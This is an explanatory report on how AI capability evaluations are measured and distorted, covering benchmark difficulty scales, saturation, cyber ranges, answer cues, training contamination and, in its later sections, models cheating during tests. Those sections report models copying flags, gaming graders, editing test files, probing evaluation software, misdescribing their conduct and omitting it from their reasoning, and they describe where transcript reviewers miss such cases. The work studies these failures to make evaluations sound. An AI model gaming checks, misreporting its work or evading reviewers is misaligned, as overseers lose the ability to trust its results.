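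The times are rough. In a March note, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates by researchers or experts fall within a factor of four. Such estimates are the only times available for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and for most of the longer ones. METR suspects that it has overestimated the length of most of the longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. But Kwa and colleagues say the true lengths may be greater, because they counted only successful attempts and people often failed more than half the time on longer tasks. It is unclear which bias is larger.

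### Learning difficulty from models' results

Examiners have long measured difficulty without timing anyone. They design school and university tests using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question is hard if even people who do well on the rest of the test get it wrong.

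Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had taken every test, but the overlaps allowed them to compare models that had no test in common. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach, with a different scale, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

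The data alone do not fix the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling all of them and halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. WinoGrande is a large collection of pronoun puzzles in the style of the Winograd schemas. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The formula predicts that they score about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. An ability of 2.65 means little by itself, so the researchers suggest comparing differences in ability with familiar gaps, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or converting abilities into time horizons, with which they correlate strongly.

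On this approach, a surprising score is one well above what the formula predicts from the model's results on other benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google more for tasks that involve images.

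That reading is plausible, but contamination or an unintended way of satisfying the grader would produce the same gap. The formula identifies scores that need explaining, but evaluators have to find the explanation by examining the questions and the models' attempts.

The method also can't detect a shortcut that every model uses on a benchmark. The shortcut raises all the scores, so the formula gives the benchmark a low difficulty and no model stands out. Human times are more useful here because they don't depend on the models. If people take the intended route, the shortcut will show up as models succeeding on tasks that, judged by human times, look too long for them.

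Few models have done well on new benchmarks, so most scores are near zero, where even large differences in ability hardly change the predicted score. Ho and colleagues think their method therefore tends to overestimate how difficult the newest benchmarks are. Threshold tests are often new and hard, so the first high score on one will probably look more surprising than it should.

A single ability score may also partly reflect the model's size. Kearns examined two existing ways of extracting abilities from benchmark scores. Statistical methods borrowed from psychology tend to find one dominant ability, which is largely a stand-in for size. Methods based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance, don't account for measurement error, so they fit the quirks of particular tests. Kearns combined the two in a method that treats size as influencing ability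 and ability as influencing scores, and that allows for measurement error. On a public collection of results, the combined method predicted scores on unseen tests better than the scaling-law method and fitted the data more parsimoniously than the psychological one.

Because a larger model usually does better on almost everything, separating size from skill would help show whether a model that passes a threshold test has gained the particular skill the test is meant to measure. But the leading AI companies rarely publish their models' sizes, so outsiders would struggle to apply Kearns's method to the models that worry them most.

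Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for trusting a scale of this kind when it is tied to an outside measure such as human time:

- The tasks are representative of real ones.
- One number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well enough.
- The outside measure is accurate and means the same thing for every task.
- The outside measure predicts difficulty.
- Equal steps on the outside measure correspond to equal steps in difficulty.

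They assume the first three conditions and check only the last two. METR's tasks do well on the fourth condition overall but fail the fifth in the 2-to-30-minute range. The first three conditions are at least as important for a threshold test, and the evidence on contractors and messy tasks gives reason to doubt the first and third.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to avoid timing people on every new benchmark. The method estimates task difficulty from models' results, calibrates that scale against existing human times, and predicts how long people would take on new tasks. This is much cheaper, but the predicted times depend on the models' results. If models share an unnoticed shortcut on a new task, the method will probably predict that people would finish it quickly too.

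### When models outgrow the tests

A difficulty scale becomes saturated when models pass nearly everything on it, because it can then no longer distinguish between them. Cybench had reached this point by February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring close to 100%. The best result without hints in the original single-attempt Cybench tests was 17.5%.

Under the formula for benchmark scores with α set to 1, a model whose ability matches the difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. A model four units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one that is a unit better still scores 99.3%. The same one-unit improvement adds 23 percentage points in the first case and about one in the second. On Cybench, which has only 40 tasks, one point is less than a single task, which is worth 2.5 points. Once a model has solved nearly all of them, a high score from its successor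 gives almost no information about whether the successor is slightly or vastly better.

METR's tasks have also become too easy. According to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes, and 94% on those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. Nearly all the information about its time horizon therefore came from a small number of longer tasks. Reportedly, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

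A few tasks can change a horizon greatly at this end of the scale. In its March note, METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours with all the tasks, but at 7 hours and 11 minutes with only its private tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks. On one of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine and that the set had too few long tasks to give a stable estimate. The jump from Opus 4.5 looks like a sign that Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and the model was also strong on other tasks of the same type.

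METR also altered the data for the same model, Opus 4.6, so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only raise the model's success rate, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently and extend further towards long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply. Estimates at the long end of the scale therefore depend partly on the shape of the curve that METR chose.

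Another forum post, *how to game the metr plot*, makes a related complaint about 2025, when the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours. METR had only 14 tasks in that range and their topics were public, so a company could have raised its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. METR's main defence is that the long-run trend of horizons doubling every six or seven months is much more reliable than the figure for any one model. That is a good answer for people who forecast AI progress, but it is less useful for a threshold test, because a developer must decide about one model.

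### Cyber ranges

In cybersecurity, evaluators have responded to saturation with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a full attack. The best known is The Last Ones, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as stealing data from a protected database inside a simulated company. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and requires several skills. Evaluators give credit for each milestone, so they can see progress long before any model finishes.

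Long chains are hard because small failure rates compound. Suppose a model had the same chance of success at every step and could not retry. With a 95% chance per step, it would finish a 32-step attack about 19% of the time. With 99%, it would finish about 72% of the time. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro did well on Google's single-skill challenges but finished none of the multi-stage ones. The odds are better on real ranges, where a model can often retry a failed step. Still, a modest gain in reliability can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks, so a first completion is not by itself evidence of a leap in skill.

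AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Models had completed the 32-step attack before the seven-step one, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty when the steps themselves differ.

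The ranges may not stay difficult for long either, and their difficulty depends on how much computing evaluators allow. Models can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments they read and write) per run on The Last Ones, and AISI found that they got further when it raised the limit. AISI also caps tokens when it estimates time horizons from cybersecurity tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said they could no longer calculate the horizons reliably without the cap, because models would succeed too often.

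## Misleading cues and remembered answers in test questions

A question that takes people a long time can still be easy for a model if the wording gives the answer away or the answer was in the model's training data. Both causes exist before the test begins and are hard to detect from the result, which shows only a correct answer. Evaluators can more easily spot a model looking up an answer during the test, because they can read the record of the run.

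### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more challenging conditions, such as the real world. In its simplest example, a small neural network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures correctly when they kept this layout. When the researchers changed the layout, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

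At least three rules fit the original pictures: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Researchers normally test a model on examples held back from the same collection. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, but a model using any of the three rules would pass. Researchers can tell a shortcut from the intended rule only by changing something that should not matter, such as the position, and checking whether the score drops.

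Real systems have made the same kind of mistake. One program detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to help it predict whether a patient had the disease. Collecting more data often does not help. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a model can keep using the grass to identify cows however many photographs it sees.

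### A near-human score that fell to chance

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a shortcut in a test of reasoning. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it, and two statements, one of which connects the reason to the claim. For example, if the claim is "you should take an umbrella" and the reason is "it is raining", the connecting statement is "it is bad to get wet" and the wrong option is "it is good to get wet". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77% in its best run, compared with an average of 80% for people without training in the task and 50% for guessing.

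Niven and Kao doubted the result because the questions seemed to need knowledge of the world that BERT lacked. They looked for words that gave the answer away, and measured each one in two ways. A word's coverage is the share of questions in which it appears in only one of the two options. Its productivity is the share of those questions in which the option containing it is correct. The strongest single cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Someone who always picked the option with "not", and guessed when the word did not help, would score

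0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57%

across the whole dataset. On the test questions alone, where the productivity of "not" was only 52%, the same rule would score about 52%. BERT must therefore have combined many weaker cues. On the questions it found easy, it relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

Niven and Kao then deleted the claim and the reason, which left no argument to understand. BERT still reached 71% from the two options alone. Adding back the reason raised the score by four points and adding back the claim raised it by two, so they conclude that cues explain the whole 77%. This sum is rough because it combines the best runs from different conditions. The median run did worse with the reason included than with the options alone.

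Their other experiment provides much stronger evidence. They added a copy of every question with the claim reversed, which made the other option correct, so each cue word appeared equally often in correct and incorrect options. BERT, trained on the original questions, averaged 50% on the balanced set and never scored above 53%.

The test's designers had looked for this problem. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, reports that a simple language model did no better than chance, and concludes that looking at words and phrases is not enough to solve the test. But the model was too weak to find the cues. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have the same difficulty. They can check a new test only with the models they already have, and a more capable model may later pass by using a cue that the earlier ones missed.

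### The WMDP biology questions

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. Researchers often use it to check whether a safeguard has removed hazardous knowledge from a model. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing would get about 25% of them right.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing the relevant text from a model's training data would keep the model ignorant of this material. They first checked whether the test they were using, WMDP, measured knowledge at all. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%. Three existing models that saw the four options without the question scored 55%, 51% and 50%. The best of the three, Llama 3.3, has training data that reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024, so memorised answers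 are unlikely to explain its score.

The researchers removed the 405 questions (32% of the test) that all three models had answered correctly and kept the other 868. If the models' correct answers had been independent of each other, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions. The much larger overlap suggests that the cues are in the questions and would help other models too.

O'Brien and colleagues then compared a model trained on ordinary data with two models trained on data they had filtered to remove biology text. They used a weak filter for one and a strong filter, which removed more of the text, for the other.

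| Training data | All questions | Removed questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Removing the questions that were easiest to guess lowered the ordinary model's score by almost ten points. The filtered models had seen little of the relevant biology but still got about half of the removed questions right, twice the rate expected from random guessing.

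An unnoticed cue also changes how much knowledge a score implies. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and gets the others right with probability g. Its score will be

s = k + (1 − k)g

If evaluators assume that g, the model's chance of correctly guessing an answer it doesn't know, is 25%, they will infer from a score of 70% that it knows 60% of the answers. If cues raise g to 50%, the same score means that it knows only 40%.

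The model may still have known some of the answers to the removed questions. The ordinary model outscored the filtered ones by 17 to 24 points on those questions and by only about nine on the rest, so training on biology helped most on the questions with cues. These questions may test knowledge as well as offer cues, or training on biology may make a model better at using the cues. O'Brien and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they trained models on deliberately false biology documents. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although false documents should not teach correct facts. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the answers.

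The audit probably missed some cues, because it kept any question that even one of the three models got wrong. The published figures imply that, on the 868 remaining questions, the models scored between 27% and 34% without seeing the question, which is close to guessing. But part of the drop in their scores was automatic, because the researchers had used the same models' answers to decide which questions to remove.

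O'Brien and colleagues also used a version of the test that shows the model only the question. The evaluators calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. Many cues disappear because the model can't compare the options. The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on this version. It left out 197 questions that make sense only when the options are visible. It may also understate knowledge, since a model could recognise the right answer in a list without rating it the most probable reply.

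Cues mostly push WMDP scores up, so a low score is still fairly reassuring. A high score is harder to interpret because cues may have raised it, and it is also unclear whether the facts it tests would help anyone in a laboratory.

### Searching the training data

Removing cues does not help if the training data contained the test's questions or answers. This training contamination often happens by accident, because developers collect text from across the internet, where people post and discuss tests.

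The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers commonly remove documents that share long runs of words with a question, and some also remove documents with a very similar meaning. For images, Anthropic compares perceptual hashes, short codes that match when two pictures look nearly the same.

Test designers can make the search easier by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that tells developers to leave a document out of training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularised the idea. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, it is unclear whether canary strings have worked, since GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two newer models have all reproduced the BIG-bench string. This shows that some marked documents got into the training data, but it doesn't show that the test questions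 did, because people also put the string in blog posts about testing. A commenter on the post with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models writes that Google filters out text containing test questions whether or not a canary string is present.

A search of the training data for a test's exact text will miss paraphrases and translations, so finding nothing does not prove that the data is free of test material. Usually only the developer can run such a search, because the leading companies do not publish their training data. Finding a match does not show how much it raised the model's score. Anthropic had this problem with CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. Its April 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview says that Anthropic had filtered out the test's images but then found most of the questions and answers in the training text.

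### Rewritten and private questions

To estimate how much remembered answers raise a model's score, evaluators can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that has been relying on memory should do worse on them.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems from 2021. Their writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The comparison depended on the two sets being equally hard, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and then checked the match in several ways:

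- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 new ones.
- Two models whose training data dated from before GSM8k came out scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models dropped at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. It would be odd for a company to clean the training data of only its largest model, so the researchers think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

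Even the models whose scores dropped could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of them. Its original score was too high, but the model could do more than repeat answers.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the old problems, which tends to be higher if the model saw that text in training. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was moderate and had clear exceptions. One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the old text an especially high probability, and the Llemma models showed almost no drop even though a few of the problems were in their training data. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, by training on very similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the test.

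A parallel test therefore measures how much a score is inflated, but not why. It can also miss a shortcut, because writers who imitate the old questions closely may reproduce the cues in them. Making a parallel test takes a lot of work too. Zhang's team started with 2,108 problems and discarded more than 900.

Anthropic used the same approach on a smaller scale for CharXiv. It rewrote 100 items so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed roughly the same, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. This is good evidence against a large effect from memory, even though most of the original answers were in the training data. There could still be a small effect, because chance alone would typically move a 100-question result by three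 or four points at a score of about 86%, which Mythos Preview achieved on the full test without tools.

Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a test built from exam papers and textbooks, because only a few of the questions were easy to rewrite. Anthropic found a large fraction of the test's images in the training data and left its MMMU-Pro result out of the system card.

Keeping a test private prevents most leaks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzles about abstract patterns, scores models on a set it does not release. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on the first version of the puzzles and 37.6% on the second. Anthropic had trained the model on the public puzzles from the first version but had not trained it specifically for the second. A model can't recall the answers to private questions, but it can still practise on similar ones. The second version is also meant to be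 harder, so the gap between the scores does not show how much the practice helped.

By contrast, Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the same model's score of 93% on AIME 2025, a published mathematics competition. But outsiders cannot check a private test's questions for cues or mistakes, and evaluators have to send those questions to a company's servers to test its model. Zhang and colleagues kept some GSM1k problems in reserve in case the others leaked this way. Evaluators can also replace the questions regularly. Ulurmak and Kurban's (2026) survey of 373 studies, *EvalSafetyGap*, cites LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources.

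### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is harder to rewrite because its 500 problems come from the history of 12 public software projects, where the correct fixes are also public. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

One reason was that many automatic checks were faulty. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some checks accepted only one way of writing the fix, such as using a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others tested for features the description had left out.

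The other reason was contamination, which OpenAI suspected when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a parameter that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the set. GPT-5 had the reference fix and 15 turns to try different ways of getting a model to reveal what it remembered. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini recited parts of the fix and the problem text when given only a task's identification number.

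This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It is weaker evidence of how much this exposure raised their scores, because a model might recite a fix under persistent questioning without using it in a normal test, or might have solved the problem anyway. OpenAI does report evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen.

The two flaws make each other worse. When a check requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a skilled programmer who hasn't seen the answer will probably fail, while a model that remembers the name will pass. Faulty checks lower the scores of models that haven't seen the answers, which increases the advantage of remembering them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

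OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Its questioning method found less contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Most of the faults made tasks unfairly hard, but some checks were so lax that incomplete fixes passed. Human reviewers judged lax checks to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

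### Filtering out remembered solutions

Two months after OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on it, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed test material from the training data but still saw signs of memorisation, so it investigated whether the improvement depended on remembered fixes.

Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the reference fix and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution came from memory. Signs of memorisation included identical code where other approaches would have worked, and comments with the same distinctive wording. The Claude model was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also looked for copied comments. If either method flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic treated the problem as possibly memorised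 and removed it for every model.

The result depends on how high the probability must be before a problem counts as memorised, so Anthropic recalculated the scores across the whole range of cut-offs. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over Opus 4.6 at every setting, on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a version with several programming languages. Before filtering, the lead was 13.1 percentage points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on the multi-language version. A cut-off of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each set and shrank the lead by at most 3.5 points. At the strictest settings, fewer than about 30 problems were left and the scores became unstable.

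The analysis makes it hard to attribute the lead to copied code, but a model can remember something useful without copying code. If it recalls that the checks require a certain parameter, as GPT-5.2 did, and then writes its own code around that parameter, the filter may not flag the solution.

OpenAI's audit is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Its engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI called extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person. Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% means it solved about 470 problems. Even if it solved all of the other 418, it must have solved at least about 52 of the flawed ones. OpenAI may have exaggerated how hard these were, or the model may have worked out the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them.

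Anthropic's own results are similarly ambiguous. When the company loosened the filter and put suspect problems back, the older models' pass rates fell, but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The suspect problems were therefore harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of them, but it may also be better at solving hard problems.

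Anthropic's case is stronger because Mythos Preview also improved on internal tests that are not in any training data. An outside analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, estimates that the model is about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, compared with a month or two on many other good benchmarks. It raises the possibility of memorisation. The larger lead could come from memorised fixes or from a particular strength in programming. Most of the improvement was probably real, but the exact score on SWE-bench Verified deserves little weight.

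In one problem, Mythos Preview reproduced the reference fix's helper functions exactly, but only after it had derived, built and tested its own solution. A contamination filter would discard this problem, although the model could apparently have solved it without remembering the fix. Discarding a suspect success removes evidence that the model has the ability, but doesn't show that the model lacks it. To find out whether a model has the ability, evaluators have to set new problems of the same kind, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench for Astra with more recent flaws.

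## Unintended solutions found during a test

New problems stop a model from remembering the answers, but a model with a command line and internet access can still find an answer, or a way around the grader, during the test. Evaluators usually call this cheating.

### What counts as cheating

In late 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test records for unintended solutions. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* divides the cases CAISI found into solution contamination and grader gaming.

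In solution contamination, the model finds information during the test that gives the answer away. Many capture-the-flag challenges come from past competitions, so a model may search the web for a competitor's write-up and copy the flag from it. Models can also find answers without the internet, as when CAISI accidentally left a flag in a configuration file and models found it there. Unlike training contamination, solution contamination can affect a test that came out after the model did.

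In grader gaming, the model passes the automatic grader without doing the task. One CAISI task required a model to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular software flaw. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until the server stopped responding. The grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was still responding.

Under CAISI's definition, a model cheats when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluators wanted to measure and what they built. CAISI deliberately leaves aside whether the model broke a written rule or should have known better. A copied flag is no evidence of hacking skill, even if the model had good reason to think looking it up was allowed. On Cybench, models had some reason to think so, because CAISI's instructions had not ruled out searching for flags and walkthroughs. CAISI also points out that loopholes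 make comparisons unfair to models that keep to the spirit of the task.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating in a way that is closer to the everyday meaning. A model cheats if it goes outside the scope of the task, or breaks the rules, to reach its goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. AISI doesn't assume that the model meant to deceive anyone. The biggest practical difference from CAISI's definition is that AISI's also counts failed attempts. A model that tries to break into the grading software and fails has cheated by AISI's definition, but the attempt doesn't make its score any less reliable. CAISI's definition is therefore more useful for deciding what a pass proves, while AISI's is more useful for deciding how far to trust the model.

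*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, distinguishes unearned passes from violations. A pass is "unearned" if it does not reflect the intended skill. It is a violation only if the record also shows how the model got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. In one unearned pass, a model wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. The grader should have rejected the work, but the model had not cheated.

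### CAISI's audit

CAISI had too many transcripts, each the full record of one attempt, for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three AI reviewers read each transcript. The reviewers had the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case before CAISI reported it.

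The AI reviewers needed the intended solutions because designers hide flags in many different places, and a reviewer that doesn't know the intended route can easily mistake it for a loophole. While developing the system, CAISI also found it useful to start with overzealous reviewers that reported, for instance, any internet search. People checking the reported cases can dismiss false alarms, but they won't see the cases that the reviewers missed.

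| Test | Unintended route | Kind | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code that suits only the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Taking the server down without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

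These are the shares of all logs in which a model succeeded by an unintended route. They are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. They are also averages over many models, and the cases were unevenly spread among those models. On SWE-bench Verified, only o4-mini gamed the grader, on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1%. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded by searching online.

The loopholes also clustered in particular tasks. CVE-Bench tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, and CAISI audited 15 of its tasks. In at least three of these tasks, several models succeeded without exploiting the intended flaw. Each task is worth almost seven percentage points, so a model that found the loopholes in three tasks could gain up to 20 points this way. GPT-4o was among the models that found loopholes, so a model doesn't have to be advanced to do so.

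Models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one part of the audit tried to guess a Cybench flag from clues in the challenge's wording, some on most of their attempts, but no guess worked. On SWE-bench Verified, models edited the test files, but the scoring system restores those files before it grades the work. The low rates in the table are therefore due in good part to the design of the tests, and the same models could have cheated successfully much more often on tests with weaker protections.

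### Whether more capable models cheat more

CAISI (2025) warned that cheating could become a larger threat if more capable models also got better at finding new ways to cheat. Some evidence for this came from earlier work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who had built versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. The more capable models generally cheated more often.

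In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to. The models searched online for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target (including the ones they were running on) and probed the evaluation software for leaks. One attempt, on a misconfigured test, set off a security alert. AISI saw no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and it suggests that how often a model cheats depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

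Luo and colleagues had AI judges read 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks for violations, with a second judge challenging each verdict. On SWE-bench Pro, the set of coding problems that OpenAI briefly recommended, they measured the share of each model's passed problems where any successful attempt was a violation. For Anthropic's models, the share rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then dropped to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then dropped to zero for GPT-6 Astra. On most of the problems with a violation, the model had copied the official fix from the project's recorded history.

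Fable 5.1's failure on the problems where Fable 5 had cheated does not fully explain the drop. On the 36 problems that both models passed, Fable 5's share was still 67%. But Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because access to the project history and the internet varied between the runs and they did not correct for it.

These shares are hard to compare with the 0.1% and 0.2% in CAISI's audit. CAISI counted every log, including failures, while Luo and colleagues included only problems the model had passed and counted a problem if even one attempt was bad. But the counting method can't explain a gap this large. The newer models, the different problems and perhaps easier access to the fixes probably all contributed. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the rate from an older model or another test applies to the model being tested now.

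### What transcript review can miss

AISI tried the easiest check, which is to ask the model whether it cheated, and found the answers unreliable. Models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some called it permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

A model's written reasoning is not a much better sign of cheating. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. Because models reveal very different amounts of reasoning, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, counts an attempt only if the commands themselves show its purpose.

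Reading the commands works better, but AI reviewers still miss cases. METR (2025) tested them on transcripts that people had labelled. The best reviewers caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. Seeing the models' reasoning did little to help them catch cheating, because cheating usually shows up in the code.

When real cases are rare, a 5% false alarm rate means that most flagged logs are false alarms. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 logs contain a successful unintended solution, which is the rate CAISI found on Cybench. A reviewer that catches 85% of them will flag about 26 real cases and nearly 500 false ones. Somebody then has to read more than 500 transcripts, and about four real cases are never flagged. The true miss rate may be higher than METR's figures, because METR found its natural examples partly through keyword searches and odd scores, and its collection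 probably under-represents cheating that leaves neither sign.

Unintended solutions are harder to find in long transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, warns that AI reviewers often struggle with long transcripts, and that nobody has established how quickly their reliability falls. It recommends breaking transcripts into pieces and having people read a sample of the transcripts that the AI reviewer did not flag. Without that sample, an evaluator cannot estimate how many cases the reviewer is missing. The guide also suggests reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, and runs by models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

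Even people who read the same record can disagree. Two of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passes as earned or unearned and agreed on 34 of them, or 87%. But their labels were so lopsided that they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. The usual correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

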